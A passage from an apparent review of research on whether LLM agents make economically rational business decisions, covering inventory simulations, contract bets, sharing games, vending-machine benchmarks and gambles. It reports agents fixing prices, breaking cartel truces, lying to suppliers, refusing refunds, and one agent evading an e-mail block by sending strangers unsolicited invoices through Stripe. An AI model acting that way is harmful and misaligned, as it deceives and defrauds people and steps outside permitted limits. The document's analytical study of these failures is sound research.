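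| Model | Problem weeks in which it named a problem | Ran out of stock when it named one | Ran out of stock when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69% | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80% | 24% | 12% |

Even air freight takes a week to arrive, so an agent that notices a problem and runs out of stock in the same week may have been unable to prevent the shortage. The shortages would count as failures to act only if they exceeded those of the reference policy in the same weeks. The ranking also makes little sense as a measure of skill, since Grok ran out least often and still did worse than the simple rule.

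The skill scores are better evidence, but the case that the models read the situation correctly is weaker than the 84% to 88% suggests. Those figures count a problem as noticed if the model named it at any point after it began. In weeks with a problem, the models named one only 69% to 80% of the time. A model that named "port" may also have misjudged how long the congestion would last. False alarms in quiet weeks don't affect the detection figures, so a model that named every problem every week would appear to notice each one immediately. If Grok and DeepSeek raised more false alarms than the others, this could explain both their speed and their high costs.

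The reference policy also has the advantage of using the simulation's true probabilities, while the models were given only a description in words. For instance, they were told that a collapse in canal traffic might be a false alarm, but not that the odds were five to two against it. The missing probabilities may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4's 0.62 and a perfect 1.

Each model ran each scenario only once, so luck could have strongly affected the score for any single scenario. The averages are more reliable, and the 0.85 difference between the best and worst models is probably too large to be chance. The two models with negative averages are the clearest evidence that models acted badly. The simple rule doesn't use the hidden probabilities either, and an agent unsure what its diagnosis called for could have kept ordering steadily.

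*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation in which agents manage a company's finances. Only 16% of the runs lasted to the end, and five of the 11 models never completed one. People with relevant expertise did much better with the same tools and information. The study attributes the difference to how the agents allocated money and effort over time, not to their ability to analyse a situation.

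### When decisions do match stated beliefs

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern. The study offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to write a short program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, with the results of its earlier contracts in context.

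The researchers mixed tasks that every model had solved with tasks that every model had failed, so that the chance of success was 50%. A model with a chance p of success can expect to earn

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

from a contract. If it cares only about average profit, it should accept whenever p is above 50%. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, while a model that could tell the two kinds of task apart would accept half of the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

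Every model was overconfident. For example, a model that estimates its chance of success at 80% would calculate an average gain of 60 cents on a contract whose actual average gain is zero. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and earned almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts from the fifth onward, and increased its profit.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions followed from the estimates. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a cutoff above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cutoffs predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The researchers concluded that the models chose approximately rationally given what they believed, and lost money because their beliefs were wrong.

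The cutoffs also show how cautious a model is. At the cutoff, accepting and declining must be equally good, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is utility and w is the profit so far. With a cutoff of 80%, losing a dollar must hurt four times as much as gaining one helps. All the models had cutoffs that implied some risk aversion.

Barkan and colleagues also report that every model's utility rose with money, as a rational chooser's should. This adds little evidence of rationality, because the equation gives a rising utility function for any cutoff between 0% and 100%. The evidence for rationality is how well the cutoffs predict decisions. Even this is weak for a model that accepts nearly everything, because a very low cutoff would predict its decisions almost perfectly whether or not the model used its estimates.

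Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement also has two possible explanations. Its acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to high risk aversion, which makes a small loss of confidence enough to change many decisions. But Sonnet may also have learned from its failures to discount its own estimates. It would then have a knowing-doing gap in which its actions were better than its stated beliefs.

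The experiment made it easy to act on a belief. The researchers fixed the payoffs, asked for a yes or no answer, and urged the models in the prompt to decline any contract they weren't confident about. They also switched off the reasoning that some of the models normally do before answering, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before estimating its chances. In *STOCKTAKE*, by contrast, an agent that correctly diagnosed a congested port still had to decide how many units to order, by which route and from whom.

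The two studies tested different beliefs, so their findings are compatible. An agent may be good at recognising a delayed shipment and bad at judging its own abilities. If it ran a shop, it could lose money both by ordering the wrong amount and by accepting jobs it can't complete.

### Looking inside one model

A model's written statement may leave out information that the model holds internally, or include information that plays no part in its choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for such differences in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI reasoning model whose internals researchers can inspect. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze, which is not an economic task. The prompt always showed the full map.

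The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict its position and whether it had the key. They used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under the model's estimated beliefs, minus the expected value of the move it chose. Suppose the model's internal activity suggests an 80% chance that it is in one corridor and a 20% chance that it is in another. If going up is worth 1 in the first corridor and 0 in the second, and going left is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, then going up has an expected value of 0.8 and going left 0.2. A model that goes left has a gap of 0.6.

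Over 3,194 moves, the average gap between the model's belief and its action was 0.467 when it had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Reasoning seemed to improve the match even though the classifiers then identified the model's exact position only 13% of the time, down from 35% before reasoning. The model may have become less certain of its position, or it may have stored the information in a form that the classifiers read less well.

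The comparison depends on the estimated values, but for immediate answers these predicted only 29% of new moves, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. For answers given after reasoning, they predicted 45%. The results therefore suggest that the gap narrowed, but the measured size of the change is unreliable.

Other parts of the study rely less on these estimates. In three cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate question, that the way was blocked. It may not have used that information when it chose the move. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured at each point in its reasoning, and asked it six factual questions about the maze at the same points. The favoured move changed 682 times, and the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a bad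 one 161 times. In 66 of those switches, all six answers stayed correct, so a misreading of the maze is unlikely to explain them.

The written reasoning still influenced the model's choices. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning it had written for a different situation, it gave the move that went with that reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for its original choice. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best move usually changed the model's choice, and did so 62.5% of the time even when the model had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%.

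### Why a correct diagnosis may not lead to a good order

One possible explanation is that a model's stated reasons don't drive its actions. The transplanted reasoning and the match between estimates and decisions in the contract study are both strong evidence against the simplest version of this idea. But a model can write several things that support different actions, and it may act on a later statement instead of an earlier, correct one. Gemma wrote that the untried buttons had infinite values, then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The sample answer and GPT-4's tendency to adjust a correct stock formula fit this pattern, though neither shows which sentence caused the choice.

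The expensive runs in *STOCKTAKE* are better explained by poor weighing of costs. DeepSeek identified the right problem and chose suitable kinds of measures, but bought far too much. Sonnet mostly used air shipments during real disruptions, but they still cost more than they saved.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) suggests why models might weigh costs badly. It treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which takes whichever step looks best at the moment without working out where it leads. This fits Sonnet's empty shelves. An order in week 22 would have cost money at once and arrived by sea only in week 25, so skipping it looked better that week. It fits DeepSeek's reaction less well, because DeepSeek paid immediately to avoid a later shortage. But a greedy model could still overspend if it judged each protective measure separately and never added up their total cost.

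The models' knowledge may also have been too general to fix a quantity. Suppose port congestion will hold up all sea shipments next week. Flying in a unit that prevents a missed sale saves $5, because the sale was worth $20 and the flight costs $15. If the importer would have had enough stock anyway, the flight wastes $11, because the same unit could have come by sea for $4. Ignoring storage costs, another unit is worth flying in only if the chance q that it prevents a missed sale satisfies

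5q > 11(1 − q),

or q above about 69%. With normal demand, the importer should therefore fly in about 18 units if its shelves would otherwise be empty and about 8 if it will have 10 in stock. If it will have 18 or more, it should fly in none. The diagnosis is the same in all three cases, and an agent that knows only that the port is congested can't tell which of them applies.

Imprecise knowledge would explain why models do well in yes-or-no decisions and badly when they have to choose an amount. It can't explain Gemma's choices, because Gemma had calculated the values and only had to pick the highest. It also can't fully explain why two models did worse than the simple rule in *STOCKTAKE*, because they had the prices and the normal level of demand, which is most of what the rule needs. Poor weighing of costs seems the most likely explanation for their results, though false alarms may have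 contributed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests having an ordinary program carry out the algorithm that a model writes. This remedy could also test whether a model follows its own policy. In *STOCKTAKE*, a model could write its ordering rule as code before the first week, and researchers could compare the cost of the code's orders with the cost of the model's own weekly orders. If the code did much better, the model had a good policy and failed to follow it. If both did badly, the researchers could give the model the true probabilities and see whether its rule improved. A large improvement would mean that not knowing the probabilities was the main obstacle, and little change would suggest that the model couldn't turn good information into a sensible order.

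## What is a business agent trying to maximise when nobody has said?

It is usually impossible to tell what an agent is trying to maximise from its actions alone. An agent that gives a discount may be trying to please the customer, or it may be trying to make money and doing it badly. Telling the agent to maximise its bank balance removes some of this ambiguity, but in simulations, agents given that instruction have colluded to fix prices, broken agreements and misled suppliers.

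Economic rationality requires one stable goal, but agents in some real shops have had several aims and no way to trade them off.

### How experiments fix the goal

Economists have the same difficulty with people. Someone who pays too much in a laboratory market may be confused, or may like the item. The standard solution is induced value, in which the experimenter ties each subject's reward to a stated payoff. Vernon Smith set out the theory in *Experimental economics* (1976). Suppose the experimenter promises to buy a plastic token from the subject for $10. The token is then worth $10 to anyone who prefers more money to less, whether or not they like the token itself. A subject who buys it for $7 earns $3, and one who buys it for $12 loses $2, so the experimenter can count the second purchase as an error.

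The method works only if the subject understands the rules and cares about the reward. In *Method in Experiment*, Smith (2002) points out that every experiment tests such assumptions along with the theory. If a subject pays $12, the theory may be wrong, the instructions may have been unclear, or the payoff may have been too small to matter.

Researchers can't pay a language model, and a promised reward is only text in the prompt, so they have to rely on the model treating the stated payoff as its goal. A stated payoff can be enough to identify a mistake. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked models that anyone can download to play an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. Accepting an offer meant earning that wage permanently, and the stated objective was to maximise lifetime income.

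Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and the offer is $40. A worker who accepts loses $10 a day for life and gives up the chance of a better offer. No degree of impatience can justify this, yet nearly all the models accepted some offers below the benefit. Because the prompt stated the goal, these answers were mistakes.

### A written utility function and a vague brief

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, wrote down a complete goal for a different kind of task. An agent has to answer a question using tools with set prices, such as 18 units for a keyword search and 260 for a "deep research" tool, and it must stay within a budget. The researchers define the utility of an attempt as

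- R − λC for a correct answer within the budget,
- −λC for a wrong answer within the budget,
- −∞ for going over the budget,

where C is the total cost, R is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight on cost.

Exceeding the budget is an error whatever the values of R and λ, because it makes the utility −∞. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time.

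Spending too little is harder to judge. On 115 questions that needed deep research, the whole process cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the tool with a budget of 202, used it once with 370, and used it three times with 644. If λ is 1 and a correct answer is worth 500 units, paying 322 for it leaves 178, so GPT-5.4 should have paid. If the answer is worth only 300, paying loses 22, so giving up immediately is better. The agents saw the prices and the budget, but Wu and colleagues don't mention telling them R or λ. GPT-5.4 probably made a mistake, since the task was to answer the question, but the prices and budget alone don't prove it.

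The Stockholm café's brief, to be profitable, friendly and easygoing, was much vaguer. Suppose a customer wants $5 back for a coffee that has gone cold. The refund is the right decision only if the owner values the friendly gesture at more than $5. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, notes that Mona, the café's agent, lost money on one event for the sake of exposure. The brief doesn't make clear whether that was an investment, a friendly gesture or a bad deal.

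### Bad at profit, or good at something else?

Suppose a snack costs a shop $8 and an agent sells it to a regular customer for $7. The agent may not know the cost, or it may know it and consider the customer's pleasure worth losing a dollar. Economists call this an identification problem, because more than one combination of goals and abilities fits the same behaviour. More sales records won't solve it by themselves, because any list of actions fits at least one goal, such as the goal of taking exactly those actions.

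An owner can learn more by changing the agent's circumstances and watching how it responds.

| Why the agent gives the discount | It sees the $8 cost | The same discount becomes more expensive to give | Someone reminds it of the profit goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants profit but doesn't know the cost | Stops | No change while the cost is hidden | No change |
| It values the customer's pleasure as well as profit | Continues | Gives fewer discounts | Little change |
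| It loses sight of the goal during a conversation | May continue | No clear pattern | Stops, at least for a while |

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the best evidence from real shops, found that the company's vending agents regularly put pleasing customers above profit and gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, priced everything at $1 for a "happy hour". It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

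The agent seems to have sold the credit because it thought the deal was good for the shop, not out of deliberate generosity. It called the sale an "incredible business investment". When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent worked out that the goods would cost about $493,345 and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The agent could therefore do the calculation, and it would have had no reason to cancel if it had valued its customers' pleasure at half a million dollars.

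The third explanation fits best. Andon Labs reports that reminders of the profit goal, from its staff or from well-meaning customers, helped keep agents on track. But the reminders also included instructions to consider whether plans were feasible, so they may have helped by prompting the agents to calculate. A customer also persuaded the happy-hour agent to put "trust" and "business" scores in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent focused more on those scores than on profit. If so, the customer had effectively given it a new goal.

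Andon Labs blames the models' training as helpful chatbots. *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), an interview with the company, gives the same explanation, that models fall back on their assistant training even when the prompt tells them to be entrepreneurial. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require running the same shop with two versions of a model, one with the training and one without.

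Sometimes a terrible sale needs neither explanation. In another case, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only names, so it couldn't tell the impostors from the employee. It may have been following what it took to be its employer's orders.

### Do models prefer to share?

Sharing games offer a more controlled way to look for goals other than money. Economists often describe such goals with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In the notation of *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015), slightly simplified, someone who receives x while another person receives y has utility

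U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The weight α measures how much an agent dislikes having less than the other party, and β how much it dislikes having more. Suppose an agent can keep a $10 margin or split it equally with a customer. Keeping it gives the agent and customer payoffs of (10, 0), which the agent values at 10 − 10β. Splitting it gives (5, 5), which the agent values at 5, so splitting is better for the agent if β is above 0.5.

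Each dollar the agent gives away costs it $1 and narrows the gap by $2. That narrowing is worth 2β to the agent, where β is the value it places on narrowing the gap by $1. If β is above 0.5, it should keep giving until the split is even, and if β is below 0.5, it should give nothing. Only when β is exactly 0.5 is partial sharing as good as giving nothing or splitting evenly.

Cook and colleagues used a version of the dictator game to estimate these weights. The model proposes a share of a pot for another player. If the other player rejects the offer, the model keeps the whole pot, so it has no financial reason to offer anything. Most of the ten models tested usually offered close to half when they played the game themselves. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

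The weight on being ahead was above 0.5 for eight of the nine models with usable estimates, ranging from about 1.5 to 3.7. Cook and colleagues cite average weights of 0.42 and 0.49 for people, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do. Their table reports the weight, which they call α, as a logarithm, so its values need converting.

The sizes of the estimated weights deserve little trust. At a weight of 1.5, having $10 while the other player has nothing is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the chooser would rather destroy the money, which the game doesn't test. The data also can't determine how large the weight is. How often a model makes each offer depends on how steeply utility rises up to an even split and how steeply it falls beyond it, both relative to the randomness in the answers. Two slopes can't determine three unknowns (the two weights and the amount of randomness).

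For Mistral Small 3.1, the published estimates are about 1.53 for the weight on being ahead, 2.09 for the weight on being behind and 0.29 for randomness. Values of 0.75, 0.13 and 0.07 predict almost the same offers. The data can therefore show that the weight on being ahead is above 0.5, which is enough to explain the even splits, but not that it is three times the human average.

A nearly even split may not reflect a preference. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that offers of around 40–50% "are commonly accepted". This makes sense in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. In this game, a rejection would have given Phi 4 the whole pot, so it had confused the rules. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, made a similar offer of 45%, but it had correctly noted that it would keep the whole pot if the other player refused, so its offer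 looks like a preference.

An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), fitted the same formula to models' choices in the ultimatum game. It first checked that each model could calculate what both players would receive. A similar check might have caught Phi 4's confusion.

### The same payoffs in a different setting

The sharing could disappear when the prompt described the model's role differently. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when asked to advise Player A, but offered about 44% when told to take the role of Player A. A shop agent is more like the adviser because it manages someone else's money, so a dislike of having more than the other party is a weaker explanation for its generosity.

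Cook and colleagues also turned the game into a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's payoffs are the same as Player A's, but the models' offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models reached zero. Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers think offers fell partly because the new setting no longer led the models to recall published research on sharing games.

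The change doesn't prove that the models were inconsistent, since a person could reasonably share with a fellow player and refuse to give a bank a discount. But it matters to a shop owner, because if a model is more generous when a situation feels personal, a customer may get a discount by chatting on Slack that they wouldn't get by sending a formal purchase order.

Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues had the models play 60 fictional people, and for most models the choice of person explained less than 6% of the variation in offers. Gemma 3 was the exception, at about 65%. Its offers rose above zero when it was given a persona, but they were lower when the fictional person had studied business, education or a technical subject.

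The researchers could also change the offers by altering the model's internal activity. They measured how that activity differed between prompts that called the model "rationally optimizing" and prompts that called it "fair and equitable", then added or subtracted the difference while it played. This moved offers towards zero or towards half, even though they had derived the adjustment from the currency trade and applied it to the original game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that an adjustment derived from the dictator game raised or lowered giving in games about trust and contributions to a common fund. Separate misunderstandings of each game's rules would not easily explain why one adjustment affects several games. These models therefore probably have something like a preference for sharing, though it depends heavily on the setting.

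### When only the bank balance counts

If a vague goal lets an agent drift towards pleasing customers, the obvious remedy is to state the goal exactly. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs uses the system prompt to tell the agent that only its final bank balance counts, which is about as close to induced value as a prompt can get.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail, pay and trade with one another, but each has its own score. TechFeed reports that a July 2026 round ended with balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

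All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 100 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest and split evenly when prices are equal. With everyone at $2.15, each agent sells about 33 drinks and earns about $21.70. If Sol drops to $2.14, it sells all 100 and earns $64. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, everyone's profit disappears, and two days of this would cancel Sol's first-day gain. Breaking the agreement therefore serves the stated goal only if the rivals are slow to react or the year is almost over. Real customers are also less sensitive to a single cent, so undercutting would be less profitable than in this example.

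TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. The model noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. It also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

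Some of this conduct was profitable. Claude World reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, although it had also ordered from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. In its review of the year, the model listed refusing refunds as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars. Neither decision was an error when judged by the goal in the model's prompt.

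High profits don't require such methods, since GPT-6 Astra didn't lie to suppliers and still earned more on Vending-Bench 2 than any of these Claude models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors, showed none of their deception and earned much less. But like much weaker models, it also fell for dishonest suppliers, so its honesty explains at most part of its low score.

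The next model, Claude Fable 5, went the other way. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it lying to a supplier about a rival's quote and planning to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that, in other simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. Both models can pursue the same stated goal, so the prompt alone doesn't determine how far a model will go to achieve it.

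A simulation can leave out costs that would reduce a real bank balance. Suppose a cartel adds $2,000 to a year's profit but carries a 1% chance of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $5,000, so even an owner who cared only about money should refuse to join. An agent in a simulation without a regulator faces no such fine. It may also suspect that nobody can get hurt. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment.

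The refunds of $8.54 are a striking change from the behaviour of the 2025 agents that sold everything for $1. The one-sentence goal can't be assumed to explain the whole change. The 2025 shops also had profit as a goal, but they used older models and had real customers who spent weeks looking for weaknesses. A fair test would run the same model in the same simulation with and without the sentence about the bank balance.

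### "As much money as you can"

Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents $300 each, a computer and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In 72 hours, the agents earned nothing and sent 2,797 e-mails, and two of them sent real strangers $12,431 in invoices for work that nobody had ordered.

Almost all of that sum came from an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which sold reviews of public software code. It e-mailed free reviews to the code's owners until its e-mail providers blocked it. To get around the block, it used the payment company Stripe, which e-mails invoices on a seller's behalf, to send 50 invoices totalling $12,350. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive, but decided that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free review. An agent running on Grok 4.5 invoiced another $81 in the same way. Bottleneck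 Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

By sending the invoices, the agent was probably both bad at making money, even by the standard in its prompt, and indifferent to a limit that most owners would take for granted. The invoices averaged $247 and cost almost nothing to send. If each had a 1% chance of being paid by mistake, the batch would bring in about $124 on average, so sending them made sense under a literal reading of the prompt that ignored later losses. But a seller can lose its payment account over complaints, and with it every later sale.

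Other agents did too little. One, running on the model Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 of the 72 hours. It may have given up, or it may have concluded that nothing it could do was worth the money. A stated goal doesn't remove the identification problem here, because an agent can do nothing either because it searched poorly for ideas or because it judged the market accurately.

The wording of the goal caused a different problem in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The agent's prompt was to "grow this business as much as possible, now", without specifying whether growth meant users, revenue or profit. To raise its user count, the agent spent $99.50 on a service that pays people to test apps, and it set up the campaign to encourage the testers to pay for the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. User numbers rose from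 61 to 66. If all five new users came from the campaign, each cost about $20 and brought in no revenue. Making the app free was a sensible way to gain users but a poor way to gain revenue, so whether it was an error depends on which kind of growth the prompt meant.

### What a usable objective needs

An owner's objective has to include a time horizon, because the right decision can depend on how much time is left. Suppose a $3 refund raises the chance that a regular customer stays from 50% to 90%, and a regular brings in 50 cents of profit a week. The refund is worth 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.20 a week and pays for itself after 15 weeks. An agent judged only on its balance on December 31 should therefore stop giving such refunds in mid-September, even though an owner who plans to stay open should keep giving them.

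The owner therefore needs to give goodwill a value on the last day. They could add the expected future profit from regular customers to the final balance, along with the value of unsold stock. Even a rough estimate would let the agent weigh the goodwill a refund earns against its cost, and would let the owner check whether the agent was being "friendly" enough. It would also have ruled out the happy hour, since one customer's goodwill could not plausibly be worth $49,000 to a vending machine business.

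Simulations may have to change too. If refunds don't affect later sales in a simulation, an agent that refuses them is responding correctly to the simulation but learning the wrong way to run a real shop.

Risk limits are easy to state badly. The −∞ utility in EcoAgent-Bench works because the agent knows each tool's price before paying. In a shop, nearly every order carries a small chance of disaster, and any chance of −∞ makes the expected utility −∞, so an agent that applied the formula literally could order almost nothing. An owner could instead accept at most a 1% chance of running out of cash in a given month, and require approval for any commitment above, say, a tenth of the current balance. With about $1,000 in the account, the approval rule would have stopped the sale of $50,000 in credit.

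Legal and ethical limits need to be concrete. Opus 5 fixed prices even though it could name the law this might break. The Qwen agent considered whether its invoices were acceptable and wrongly decided that they were. Telling it to "act ethically" would still have relied on its judgement, so an owner needs a specific rule, such as "send an invoice only to someone who has placed an order". The profit calculation can include a fine or a loss of reputation, but an owner who wants no price-fixing at all should prohibit it outright, so that a large enough profit can't justify it.

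Writing the objective down doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, as the discounts at Andon Labs' machines showed. Some limits are safer built into the tools than written in the prompt. The people who talked an agent into selling MacBooks for $5 never got them, because a person still had to approve each purchase. A payment tool could likewise block any invoice that has no matching order.

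Strict rules can also lose a business sales. In Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers because of the 24-hour delivery rule. An objective that stated the purpose of the deadline and put a value on a lost sale would have given the agent a reason to check whether it could deliver on time before refusing.

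## Do larger models and reasoning training close the gap?

Reasoning before answering closes most of the gap on simple gambles, where the leading reasoning models' choices almost exactly match expected-value calculations. More reasoning also raises most models' profits in business simulations, but model size predicts profit poorly. In a simulated coffee market, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned almost three times as much as Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's larger range.

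The gambles mainly test whether models handle odds correctly, while the coffee market tests whether they reach a stated goal.

### Gambles in words and gambles as histories

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles and compared the choices with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the gamble with the higher expected value.

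| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Some prompts stated the odds, while others showed only a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble, such as 15 payoffs of $100 and five of nothing. The researchers also turned the gains into losses, swapped the order of the options and varied how much explanation they asked for. That made 324 questions per model, and they asked each one ten times.

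The models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models from 2025, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the imaginary chooser's. The correlations were below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which answer without reasoning at length. The correlation for people was only 0.14, but no leading model chose much like people.

Some of this difference comes from how the study scores choices. The imaginary chooser is not risk-averse, so taking the certain $3,500 counts against a model, although someone with square-root utility should take it (√3,500 ≈ 59.2, while 0.8 × √5,000 ≈ 56.6). The study's measure of framing has a similar flaw. It counts a model as consistent if it switches options when gains become losses, but a risk-averse chooser would take the certain $3,500 and also prefer a certain loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000.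 That chooser would score zero on the pair.

Sensitivity to order is better evidence of a mistake, because the order of two gambles carries no information. The order strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models.

All the leading models moved away from the expected-value choices when they were given payoff histories instead of stated odds. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. Lack of memory doesn't explain it, since the histories filled a tiny part of the context window and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

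This matters for business because an agent's sales records show past outcomes without stating their probabilities. However, an agent with the right tools could use a program to calculate the averages, which would remove much of the difficulty.

### Reasoning training or reasoning time?

A reasoning model usually differs from a conversational one in size and age as well. Ge and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing open models from the same family. They summarised each model's choices with the formula

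chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where V is how much the model values a gamble and β is how reliably it picks the one it values more. Suppose A is worth 0.01 more than B on a scale where the largest payoff counts as 1. A model with a β of 57 picks A about 64% of the time, one with a β of 1,000 almost always picks it, and one with a β of 0.01 is tossing a coin. The researchers capped β at 1,000.

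| Model | β for gains / losses, stated odds | β for gains / losses, histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (reasoning) | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (reasoning) | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
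| Olmo-3-32B-Think (reasoning) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 235 |

When the prompt stated the odds, the reasoning version in each family chose far more reliably. The Olmo reasoning models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters showed no visible difference in reliability. When given histories instead, Qwen2.5-Math lost nearly all its reliability. A high β doesn't guarantee good choices, because a model can reliably prefer the worse gamble. Ge and colleagues found that most of the open reasoning models moved well away from expected value when they saw histories. These estimates are rough, since they come from variations on only three pairs.

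Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. The conversational Olmo 7B model complicates this explanation. It began as a copy of the reasoning model after its first stage of reasoning training, but after further training for conversation, it chose like other conversational models. Reasoning training may therefore help only if the model still reasons before it answers.

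Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this more directly by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. They offered models choices such as $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. With reasoning on, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, although the prompt set no goal. With reasoning off, models' choices often barely depended on expected value. Reasoning also made the models more consistent on tests of four axioms behind expected utility, including transitivity.

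Asking a conversational model to write more isn't a substitute for reasoning training. In the study by Ge and colleagues, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of these models closer to the expected-value choices, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement.

### Mistakes that survive reasoning

Reasoning can make a model easier to steer away from rational choices. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it to act angry, it gambled even when the certain payment was worth more. A model could calculate the expected values correctly in its written reasoning and then disregard them because a frightened person would avoid the risk.

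The researchers had requested this behaviour in the prompt, so the model was partly following instructions. They also induced emotions by changing the model's internal activity, which had smaller effects and left its choices sensitive to the odds. They didn't test whether an angry customer message would affect a model in the same way.

Even without induced emotion, most of the models nearly always preferred a gamble with known 50% odds to one with the same prize and unknown odds. This costs nothing in a single choice if the chooser has no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. In a shop it can be expensive. Suppose a familiar snack earns $50 a week and a new one is equally likely to earn $100 or nothing. For one week, the two are worth the same on average. Over ten weeks, the familiar snack earns $500. An agent that tries the new one for a week and then keeps the better seller earns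 on average

0.5 × (10 × $100) + 0.5 × (9 × $50) = $725.

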